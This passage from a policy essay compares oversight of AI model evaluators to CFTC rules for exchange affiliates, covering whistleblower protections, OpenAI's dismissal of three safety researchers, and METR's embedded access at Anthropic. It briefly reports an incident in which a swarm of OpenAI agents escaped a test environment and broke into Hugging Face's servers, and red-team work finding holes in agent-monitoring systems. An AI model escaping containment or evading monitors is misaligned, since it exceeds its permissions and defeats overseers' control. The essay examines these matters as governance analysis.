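A company can also use employees' shares to keep them quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements promising never to criticize the company, and threatened those who refused with the loss of shares they had already earned. Those who signed were also not allowed to mention the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, left without signing. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

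The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking developers not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), about half of the signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that they did not yet trust their employers not to retaliate. In the 2025 text of its policy, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

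Review before publication has also caused disputes. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AI. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and said the company had increasingly restricted his publications. Both men were explaining why they had left, so their accounts give only one side. Under the banks' rule, lawyers and compliance officers may read a draft but bankers may not. An AI developer could likewise let security staff review drafts to remove secrets but not let lobbyists review them.

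California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. The Act does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of these reports, even when the developer has invited them in.

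### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked the nonprofit METR to investigate independently. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

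OpenAI said Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. On October 8 the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The table combines the letter with their public posts.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
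|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning; METR's technical contact in the investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and shared no company secrets |
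| Wang | Co-led the program on safety cases | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been using it for recruiting, had asked for the access to end, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation, without details of what he had said or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety told him of his dismissal and a security guard then walked him out. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

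The three also used the letter to answer rumors. In September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that raised security concerns. The three denied being the source and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard that colleagues suspected them over a memo to the board, but OpenAI had never raised this with them.

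OpenAI denied retaliating against the three researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations by the three, and did not link their dismissal to METR or Hugging Face. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. OpenAI circulated the memo the day before the three went public, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

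OpenAI also told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests some of the mishandling involved this work, which fits Korbak's account of what he heard, but it doesn't show that OpenAI objected to his candor. An employee who helps outsiders examine a serious incident handles a lot of confidential material and could pass on something the investigation didn't need.

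OpenAI invited METR in, which is some evidence that it did not want to punish contact with outside evaluators. But a company can welcome an investigation and still resent the employee who was most forthcoming. Korbak and colleagues concede that the policies were developing "in real time", so both sides may sincerely believe they are right about whether he broke one.

OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the matter. Wang's request to the IT department and Balesni's messages to his managers should have left records. METR has its side of the correspondence with Korbak but declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not discussing former employees in public, but outsiders can't easily tell from its silence whether it does.

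A similar dispute had arisen in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over a document he had shared with outside researchers. He said the company had told him he would have received just a warning if he had not sent the board a memo on security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. The two disputes show how easily a confidentiality rule can conflict with the work of safety staff, who need to talk to outsiders more than most employees do. They don't establish a pattern, especially since companies with valuable secrets do dismiss people for sharing them.

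Staff who remain may become more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. An engineer who is unsure what METR is allowed to see will probably send less, and METR may never know what it missed. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also asked it to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to give embedded evaluators lasting access. OpenAI says it still intends to bring in such evaluators.

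The head of safety told Korbak that he had lost his job, so a reporting line separate from product managers would not have saved it. The three researchers wrote to the board's safety committee only after they had lost their jobs. On an exchange that follows the CFTC's guidance, a committee of outside directors has authority to review the dismissal of regulatory staff. A committee with that authority at OpenAI could have examined the confidential evidence, heard the three researchers, and told the remaining staff whether the reasons for the dismissals were sound, without publishing the details.

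## Last-priority rules

A last-priority rule puts an affiliate behind every outsider who offers the same terms. It restrains the affiliate, whereas separate reporting lines and pay rules protect the people who do the checking. The CFTC proposes such a rule for exchanges whose affiliates trade for their own account. An inspector could check compliance from the trading records without judging anyone's motives.

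### The queue at one price

Many exchanges fill orders by price-time priority. An incoming sell order trades first with the highest bid and, among equal bids, with the earliest. This gives traders a reason to commit to a price early.

Under the CFTC's alternative, order-priority subordination, the exchange would still put the best price first, but at each price it would fill every outsider's bid before the affiliate's, even if the affiliate had been waiting longest. Suppose the affiliate bids 52 cents for 100 contracts, and then outsiders A and B bid the same price for 60 and 50. An order then arrives to sell 130 contracts at 52 cents.

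| Buyer, in order of arrival | Wants | Buys under price-time priority | Buys under subordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| A | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The affiliate could return to the front of the queue by bidding 53 cents. It would then buy 100 contracts at that price, and A would buy the other 30 at 52 cents. Each buyer would buy as many contracts as under price-time priority, but the seller would receive a dollar more. The affiliate can therefore get ahead of the outsiders only by offering customers a better price.

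How much this costs the affiliate depends on the smallest price step the exchange allows. If the step were a tenth of a cent, jumping the queue for 100 contracts would cost ten cents instead of a dollar, and the outsiders' priority would be worth very little. Exchanges normally choose their own price steps, so one with an affiliate could weaken the rule by choosing smaller ones. Customers might still welcome smaller steps, which let buying and selling prices move closer together.

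Going last would also mean that the affiliate tended to buy just before the price fell. In the example, it would buy only when a sell order exceeded 110 contracts, and large sellers are more likely to know something, such as that a candidate is about to withdraw. The affiliate might protect itself by bidding less, which would hurt customers in contracts that few others quote.

The exchange's matching software would apply the rule automatically, whereas the New York Stock Exchange had to catch specialists after they had traded ahead of customers. But the exchange controls the software and could still break the rule. Direct Edge, for example, ran three versions of an order type when its published rules described one. The CFTC would require an outside body to certify compliance every year. O'Boyle reports that one exchange, which the agency did not name, already fills its affiliate's orders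 last, so the rule is workable on at least some systems.

### An affiliate that makes way

The CFTC wants affiliates to quote prices in markets that nobody else will serve, but not to dominate once others arrive. It describes subordination as a "self-adjusting limit". If the affiliate is alone at 52 cents, it can buy up to 100 of the 130 contracts on offer. When A joins and bids for 60, the most the affiliate can buy falls to 70, and when B joins it falls to 20. A third outsider bidding for 20 or more would leave it with nothing. As the affiliate earns less, the exchange depends on it less and has less reason to treat it leniently.

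The affiliate could keep this role indefinitely. The agency considered a time limit, but prediction markets keep listing new contracts that need a first quote. An affiliate might be last in a long queue for a presidential election contract while also being the only firm quoting a contract on the next day's rainfall.

The CFTC also considered capping the affiliate's share of trading, perhaps tightening the cap as outsiders arrived. It decided that subordination would achieve much the same result without a moving limit to measure and enforce. A cap would also work badly in a new market, because an affiliate limited to 40% of trading would exceed the cap with its first trade if nobody else was quoting.

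The CFTC acknowledges that subordination has no effect when the affiliate is the only one quoting, because there is nobody to go ahead of it. The agency also thinks the exchange's conflict of interest in disciplining its affiliate is most acute when the affiliate is its dominant or only source of quotes. The rule is therefore weakest where the exchange has most reason to protect its affiliate. In such markets, the agency would rely on its other conditions, and it asks the public whether they are enough and whether it should add a cap after all.

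Some trading has no queue of this kind. On some exchanges, a customer can ask several firms for a price on an unusual combination, such as the results of three matches. The exchange could still favor outsiders if two firms quoted the same price, but ties are probably rare when each firm is pricing something new. In a block trade, two parties privately agree on a large deal and then report it to the exchange, so there may be no competing order to put first.

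Other exchanges divide an incoming order in proportion to the size of each bid. In the example, that would give the affiliate about 62 contracts, A 37 and B 31. The CFTC asks whether an exchange could use a proportional system to get around the spirit of its rule. As drafted, the rule requires the exchange to fill outsiders before the affiliate under any matching system, so simply switching to a proportional one would seem to violate it.

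The rule also applies only to orders at the same price. An affiliate that learned of an injury before other traders did could immediately buy from an outsider whose price was out of date, without waiting in a queue. It could also use private information to decide when to outbid everyone by a cent. Information barriers would have to address both kinds of trading.

### The market maker's duties

The CFTC would pair subordination with duties that make the affiliate useful to customers. The affiliate would have to quote continuously on both sides in every product it had undertaken to serve. Otherwise it could offer to buy when it thought the price was too low and disappear when customers wanted to buy from it. The exchange would have to file a program with the agency that set out:

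- the minimum number of hours during which the affiliate must quote
- the widest gap it may leave between its buying and selling prices
- the standards for judging its performance and the consequences of missing them

The limit on directional positions (bets that the price will move one way) would cover all the affiliate's trading on the exchange. An affiliate that made markets in football contracts therefore could not speculate freely in election contracts.

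The CFTC decided against setting the hours and gaps itself, because a gap that suits a busy election contract might be impossible to sustain in an obscure one. The exchange would therefore write its own affiliate's duties, and the agency would review them. Those duties could be no less strict than those of outsiders in a comparable program. But that limit offers no protection if no outsider has joined such a program, which is likely in the markets where the affiliate is alone.

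The agency also considered requiring that none of the affiliate's trading money come from the exchange. It left this out because the same parent company probably finances both, which would make the requirement hard to meet.

A plausible counterpart to two-sided quoting in AI evaluation is for an owned evaluator to commit in advance to running a fixed list of tests on every model and reporting all the results, so that it could not report only when the results were good.

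### An older rule for stock exchanges

US stock exchanges have had a similar rule for decades. Section 11(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress rewrote in 1975, generally bars an exchange's members from trading there for their own accounts. Paragraph (1)(G) exempts firms that mainly serve customers if their own orders yield to those of people who are neither members nor associated with members. Under the SEC's rule, a member using this exemption must let those people's orders at the same price go first, even if its own order is larger or arrived earlier.

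Section 11(a) is a good precedent for last priority but a weaker one for the CFTC's use of it. It protects the public from members generally, whoever owns the exchange, and its separate exception for market makers doesn't require them to yield. The CFTC would impose last priority specifically on market makers, because it is worried about who owns them.

### Putting outside evaluators first

Computing time and staff help are the easiest resources in AI evaluation to ration by queue, because hours are largely interchangeable. Suppose a developer sets aside 1,000 hours of computing time for safety tests before a launch. Its own evaluators ask first and want 800 hours, and outside evaluators want 500. If the developer serves whoever asks first, the outsiders get only 200 hours. If outsiders have priority, they get all 500 hours they want, and the in-house team gets the remaining 500. The developer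 could also give outsiders priority for help from the engineers who repair broken test software.

The obvious weakness in this analogy with the exchange rule is that a developer decides how many hours to provide, whereas an exchange can't control how many contracts its customers want to sell. If the developer offered only 300 hours, the outsiders would be short of time even if they were served first.

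Giving outside evaluators priority could also do harm early in training, when the in-house team may be the only one able to notice a new danger. Making that team wait could delay a warning. The rule would make more sense in the last weeks before a release, when a busy developer is most likely to neglect outside evaluators.

### The EU Code's rule on outside evaluators

Last priority could also mean that in-house testing is enough only when the developer can't find a qualified outside assessor. Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed nearly the same rule in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, while experts were drafting the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under their proposal, outside assessment before release would be the default, and a developer would be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

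Soder and Oueslati argued that testers with conflicts of interest have too much discretion over their methods, and that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. Industry representatives opposed a mandatory rule. Soder and Oueslati accepted that there were still few qualified assessors, but expected a firm default of outside assessment to give new organizations the confidence to enter the market. The CFTC would address a similar shortage by letting an affiliate act as a market maker until outside ones arrive, whereas a default of outside assessment would create demand for outside assessors from the start.

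The final Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not a signatory. The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to the most advanced models.

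Under this chapter, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test a model "in addition to internal model evaluations" as part of the developer's full risk assessment before release. To count as independent, evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which rules out any evaluator that the developer owns. The Code has two exemptions.

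One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a more capable flagship normally would not.

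The developer makes this comparison itself, so an evaluator it owns can help decide whether an outside one is necessary. The reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. It can be one the developer released before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must justify the comparison to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

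The other exemption is close to Soder and Oueslati's proposal. It applies when developers "fail to appoint" qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those they identify. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is the same four weeks. But the Code's wording is looser, because a developer could find good evaluators and still fail to appoint them if they turned down its fee or its terms on publication. The AI Office could ask about this, since the developer must explain in its report why it used no outside evaluator.

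A developer that relies on this exemption also has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose it considers a model dangerous at a score of 70 on some test, and normally holds back any model that scores above 60 in case the test missed something. Without an outside evaluation, it might lower that limit to 50. The Code gives no figure, so another developer might lower it only to 59. Developers would have good reason to find an outside evaluator if the reduction were large, but almost none if it were that small. Still, the Code imposes a consequence for relying only on in-house testing, whereas subordination has no effect on an affiliate without competitors.

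The Code says that in-house teams and outside evaluators should both have adequate access, information, computing power and time, without giving outsiders priority. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had half that time for Claude Mythos 5.1. The Code also forbids developers to store or analyze outside evaluators' exchanges with the model during these tests unless the evaluators expressly permit it.

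After release, developers of models that do not qualify as similarly safe must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A serious finding could still lead the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, although by then people may have been using it for weeks.

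### Warnings and reassurances

Under the Code, the developer decides what to do when internal and external evaluators disagree, and it may overrule the external ones. The developer's report to the AI Office, the regulator, must describe whether and how the external evaluators' input informed the decision.

Under a stricter rule, also based on the exchange analogy, an outside finding would take precedence over an internal one whenever both exist. Anthropic would then probably have had to drop the "not yet" from its August claim about the pace of its research once METR disagreed, and treat the question as open at best.

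The analogy fails because findings, unlike orders at the same price, are not interchangeable. Someone selling a contract at 52 cents has no reason to care whether A or the affiliate buys it. But two evaluators may have tested different versions of a model, with different tools, for different lengths of time. If an in-house team spent three months on a model and found that it could help build a weapon, it would be reckless to replace that finding with an outsider's reassurance after ten days of testing.

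In-house testing also should not shrink as outside testing grows, because a second evaluator may find a danger that the first one missed. Market making is different because a second market maker can do the affiliate's job.

Last priority therefore makes sense only for in-house reassurance. An in-house warning usually goes against the developer's interests and deserves more trust, like a bank analyst's "sell" rating. A rule that treated the two differently might work like this:

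| | Outside evaluator warns | Outside evaluator reassures | No outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In-house team warns** | Hold the model back | Hold it back until the disagreement has a convincing explanation | Hold it back |
| **In-house team reassures** | Hold it back | Go ahead | Go ahead only with a wider safety margin |

Holding a model back whenever either team warns would catch more dangers but also cause more delays. Suppose each team misses 30% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 10% of safe ones. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 9% of the dangerous models, but at least one would raise a false alarm on 19% of the safe ones. In practice the teams would often make the same mistakes, especially if the outsiders relied on the developer's data, so the rule would add fewer catches and fewer delays.

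Whether to trust an in-house warning depends on whose model the team is testing. If an owned evaluator also tested a rival's models, its owner would profit from a warning that delayed the rival's launch. An outsider should confirm such a warning, while a finding that the rival's model is safe would be easier to believe.

Giving in-house warnings this much force might also make them rarer. A manager who knows that a written warning will stop a launch has a strong reason to discourage anyone from writing one, or to ask for more tests first. The rule would therefore need a separate reporting line and dated drafts.

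## Equal terms for outside evaluators

Giving outside evaluators priority makes sense for only a few resources, such as computing time just before a launch. A more modest rule, which could apply more widely, would give them the same terms as the developer's own evaluators. US derivatives exchanges already work under a general rule of this kind, and the CFTC proposes a more specific one for exchanges whose affiliates trade for their own account.

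### Impartial access and incentive programs

CFTC rules require an exchange to give traders impartial access to its market and services. The exchange must have transparent criteria for access, apply them without discrimination, and charge comparable fees for comparable access. It may still charge different categories of trader different fees if it has a business reason, such as attracting market makers.

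Exchanges often attract market makers with incentive programs, which pay firms or cut their fees for quoting prices. Suppose an exchange pays its affiliate $30,000 a month to quote a new contract for 20 hours a day, with no more than four cents between its buying and selling prices. Under the CFTC's proposal, outside firms could join the program on terms at least as favorable as the affiliate's.

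A firm can enforce its right to terms "no less favorable" than those of an exchange's affiliate only if it can find out what the affiliate gets, so the exchange has to publish its terms. The firm can then compare its terms with the affiliate's, which is much easier than judging whether they are "fair". The firm also needs somewhere to complain. If an exchange denies a trader access, the trader can ask the CFTC to review the decision. Without a regulator, the trader's only option might be to trade elsewhere.

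An exchange could still favor its affiliate while formally complying. It could require members of the program to quote all 2,000 of its contracts, knowing that only its affiliate has the software to do so. It could also tell the affiliate about the program months before telling anyone else.

Equal fees can still favor an exchange's affiliate because its owner collects them. Suppose every market maker, including the affiliate, pays the exchange one cent per contract. If competition reduces a market maker's earnings to 0.8 cents per contract before the fee, an outsider loses 0.2 cents per contract. The affiliate records the same loss, but its fee stays within the group, which still takes in 0.8 cents. The affiliate can therefore keep trading after the outsiders have left.

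### What a developer would have to equalize

An evaluator needs more from a developer than a trader needs from an exchange. For each of the main terms, the table lists what an in-house team would normally have and how a developer could appear to offer outside evaluators the same.

| Term | In-house team | Equality in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Can test unreleased models and versions without safeguards | Outsiders get the finished product with its safeguards on |
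| Training information | Can look up the data, methods and earlier test results | Outsiders get a summary written for them |
| Computing power | Has an internal budget | Outsiders get the same budget, with usage limits that stop them from spending it |
| Time before a decision | Can start during training | Outsiders get the same number of days, starting after executives have settled on a launch |
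| Contact with staff | Can ask the engineer who built the system | Outsiders send written questions to one contact |
| Legal protection | Has the employer's permission to attack the model | Outsiders have permission only for attacks the developer approved in advance |
| Publication | Usually needs the company's permission | Outsiders need the same permission |

Publication is the exception to equal terms. Outside evaluators need a stronger right to publish than the in-house team has, because giving them only the same right as employees would defeat the purpose of inviting them.

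Outside evaluators also find it hard to tell whether their terms are equal. An exchange publishes its fee schedule, but an evaluator who tests a model over the internet can't see what the in-house team received. Outside evaluators who work in the developer's offices are more likely to notice if the in-house team is using a newer model or reading records that the outsiders have never seen.

### METR inside Anthropic

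Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) said the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team received company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams.

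METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove material in predefined categories of sensitive information, but Anthropic decides what falls within them. Under the transparency approach it published the day before the announcement, METR can say whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any findings depend significantly on the removed material.

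Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would therefore see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The two are most alike in their daily work, but US bank examiners work for government agencies and have a legal right to be there, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

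The new terms were still considerably better than those METR had been working under. The table compares them with the terms of three assessments METR published between September and November.

| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Ten business days with the model, plus information that Anthropic supplied | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
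| Review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, October 20 | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication and redact any part |
| Assessment of AI research acceleration, November 5 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced October 15 | Company equipment, offices and internal tools | No veto; can redact within set categories |

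Anthropic did not always use the powers it had. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions to their October review, and that they changed none of their conclusions and made only minor edits after its comments. But a reviewer who knows the company can veto the whole text may write more cautiously from the start, and that caution would not show up in a count of redactions.

### The November assessment

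METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a demanding test of equal access, because the answer depended almost entirely on the company's private records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

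METR called the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented", according to Mowshowitz. The access included measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's scores for them.

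Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a particular finding. But the company could still narrow the assessment after it had begun.

METR was free to share its main conclusions, including its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items it could not describe publicly were:

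- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement that comes from better methods instead of more computing power
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

The redacted evidence matters because algorithmic progress is a fairly direct measure of what researchers achieve, and the bottlenecks would help readers judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue. The benchmark evidence that remained is ambiguous. METR estimated 1.9 times the earlier pace using Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A reader who preferred the lower figure could not use the redacted evidence to check whether METR was right to choose a higher one.

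Some much weaker evidence stayed in. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight, and it is hard to see how it could have supported the main conclusion.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because an evaluator acting in good faith could still misread the data. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

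Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is commercial, but it also concerns safety, because helping rivals move faster could add to the danger METR was assessing. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it.

The November redactions are an imperfect test of the October terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, which is a broader right than redacting within set categories. Work on the assessment also began two months before the announcement, so the two sides may have agreed on its terms earlier. Still, narrower categories might not have changed the result much. Anthropic's announcement lists computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot share, and an assessment of research speed consists largely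 of such information.

METR had no one to appeal to when it thought a redaction went too far. It could say so publicly, but it acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions might affect its future access to companies. A trader who complains to the CFTC about an exchange takes less risk, because the exchange cannot lawfully shut the trader out just for complaining.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

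In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-like access, but until then outside evaluators had worked inside the company only on short, specific tasks. For example, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified the fixes.

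The other task was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the evaluators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to hand substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More days on site would have helped them get through the material but would not have given them the access they lacked.

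Anthropic's first trial was also small. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's agent-monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since committed to an ongoing arrangement.

Google DeepMind commits in its Frontier Safety Framework only to including external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". METR says it has piloted risk assessments with companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have also provided model access and free use.

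The developers' general policies on outside evaluation are very similar. Anthropic's policy refers to it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". An evaluator could not enforce wording like this, because the developer decides what is appropriate or feasible. Anthropic differs in having agreed a separate set of terms with METR, but a company that grants such terms voluntarily can usually decline to renew them.

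### Proposals for access

Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers (those who study how to make models behave as intended). The second comparison matters because a developer might tell its own risk team very little, and evaluators with the same access as that team would learn little too. The developer should provide anything else evaluators ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.

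Under this proposal, evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information under a narrowly defined right. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. They would also state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted.

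Charnock and colleagues also suggest that serious or unresolved complaints go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Particularly serious ones would eventually go to a government agency if the company's own governance had failed to deal with them. The first step would be fairly easy to adopt now, but a board that shares the company's commercial interest may be reluctant to overrule a redaction.

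The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, instead sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. The forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions they should meet to be credible. A minimum works even when nobody outside knows what access the in-house team has. But it doesn't rise when a developer greatly improves its own team's access, whereas an equal-terms rule would entitle outsiders to the same improvement. A minimum and an equal-terms rule could work well together.

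Most people who find faults in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They may be doctors who notice dangerous medical advice, journalists, or security researchers working in their spare time. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, praised the companies' internal testers but argued that they could not cover everything in systems that about a billion people used. For example, the testers probably did not include a fluent speaker of every language people used with the models.

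Longpre said that someone who finds a way to inject malicious code into a major software product can often rely on a safe harbor, which protects good-faith researchers from legal action. They can also report the problem through established channels, sometimes for a reward. Google alone had paid out $12 million in rewards in the previous year. Longpre said these protections generally did not extend to other kinds of AI fault, although OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer some rewards. People who found such a fault therefore tended to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media.

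He proposed a standard report form that would give the company enough detail to reproduce the fault and judge its urgency. A coordinated system would then pass the report to everyone who could help fix the fault. If one prompt got past the safeguards of several developers' models, for instance, the system would notify all of those developers. He also wanted legal protection and financial rewards for people who report such faults.

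Outside researchers cannot expect the same access as employees, but they could have similar protection for the same kind of work. An in-house tester may trick a model into explaining how to make a poison as part of the job, while an outsider who does this may be breaking the terms of service and could lose their account or be sued. A safe harbor, which is a developer's commitment not to penalize good-faith research, would remove much of that risk. It would need conditions, such as reporting the fault promptly and not harming other users. Otherwise, anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher.

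### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to be careful about who sees their most sensitive information. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

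Incidents like these are a reason to have evaluators work on site. If evaluators use the developer's equipment in its offices, the secrets need not pass through their own systems. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site work to allow stronger physical security than remote access, but they acknowledge that evaluators on site are likely to come across more secrets, sometimes by accident. They suggest that a developer could limit this risk by vetting and supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and restricting what they take off the premises.

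Some of these precautions could weaken the evaluation. If outside evaluators work on company laptops, the developer can read their drafts, just as it can read an in-house team's, so their files need the same access limits. Engineers may also be less frank when a supervisor sits in on interviews, so the developer could let staff speak to the evaluators alone.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also end up wanting a job there. Bot Mutiny reports that a member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods, though mainly to protect trade secrets. A ban on joining the developer for a year or so would also make evaluators less likely to soften a finding in the hope of an offer,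 but it might put off talented people who have few other places to work.

Secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing evidence than against showing it to outside evaluators. Anthropic let METR see the evidence it later redacted, so it evidently thought a small team could handle that material safely. Other developers could reasonably refuse an evaluator with poor security, but the November assessment makes it harder for them to argue that no outsider can ever see such material.

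Publication is harder because a rival can read whatever the public reads. A developer could sometimes replace an exact figure with a range, or say what the evidence suggested without describing the method. It could also agree to release redacted material after a fixed period, once its rivals had probably caught up. Material released a year later would come too late to affect decisions about the models it covers, but readers could use it to check whether the evaluators had judged the evidence well and whether the redactions had been necessary.

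Someone else could read the full version in the meantime. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see all of it, and backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation more quickly and with less risk of a leak. But if the two evaluators disagreed about evidence that neither could publish, readers would have little basis for choosing between them.

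## Handing supervision to an outside body

An outside evaluator with equal access works alongside the developer's own team. Financial regulators sometimes go further and move supervision of an exchange's affiliate from the exchange to an outside body. FINRA has long examined brokers owned by US stock exchanges, and the CFTC proposes something similar for derivatives exchanges. The White House and several states have begun to bring outside auditors into AI, mostly on weaker terms.

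### How FINRA came to examine exchanges' own brokers

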